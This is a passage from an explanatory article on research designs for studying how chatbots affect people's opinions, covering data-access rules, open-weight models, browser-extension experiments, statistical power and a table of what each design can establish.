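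Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data, among other conditions listed by the European Commission (2025). They must also apply separately for each service and show that their research concerns a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections or civic discourse. A study of whether a chatbot makes people slightly more supportive of a basic income might not qualify, because a change of opinion isn't necessarily harmful.

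Weller also mentioned in the talk that researchers had asked for data from the companies' own A/B tests. These data would be especially valuable because the companies have already randomised who received which version. But the law provides access only to existing data, so researchers can't use it to require a company to run a new trial or to ask its users what they believe.

Developers can offer more than the law requires, as OpenAI did when it worked with MIT. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes such partnerships in social media research as rare and highly selective, and notes that companies usually don't disclose their own experiments. It suggests using open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and test their own feeds. The closest equivalent for chatbots is an open-weight model, which researchers can download, modify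 and offer to volunteers. Researchers can also pay for access to a commercial model and write their own system prompt. Velez and colleagues used both kinds of model, but they still had to attract people to a new platform.

Researchers could use a browser extension to study people on the chatbot they already use. Piccardi and colleagues used one to rearrange feeds on X, and they explain in their guide that an extension can also rewrite individual posts before they appear. On a chatbot's website, a similar extension could add the equal-space rule to a random half of participants' messages without the company's help.

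The guide covers websites, so the method would miss conversations in phone apps. If researchers rewrote the chatbot's answers instead of the user's messages, the chatbot might contradict what the user had read, because the conversation history would still contain the original answer. With 1,256 people split between two versions, as in the team's experiment on X, the smallest effect a trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting is about 0.16 SD, or 0.07 SD if participants' earlier answers explained 80 percent of the variation.

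### What each design could establish

No design can recreate a country in which chatbots never existed, and none can recover answers that nobody recorded.

| Design | Compared with no chatbot | Compared with a rival chatbot | Compared with one rule changed | Still out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-rule trial | No | No | Yes, for the length of the trial | Slow effects and most spillover |
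| Holdout kept for a year or more | Only if some people agree to give up chatbots | Only if people keep to an assigned chatbot | Yes, including effects that build up over the year | Effects over decades, and changes in media that reach both groups |
| Whole towns, schools or workplaces | Partly, since people can use chatbots elsewhere | Yes, if the institution chooses the chatbot | Yes, including spillover within the group | Influence that crosses between groups, and national changes |
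| Chat logs linked to surveys | Association only | Association only | Suggestive, if the date of the change is known | Cause and effect, unless part of the panel is randomised |
| Surrogate index | Prediction, if a short trial made this comparison | Prediction, if a short trial made this comparison | Prediction, if a short trial made this comparison | Later influences that the early measures don't capture |
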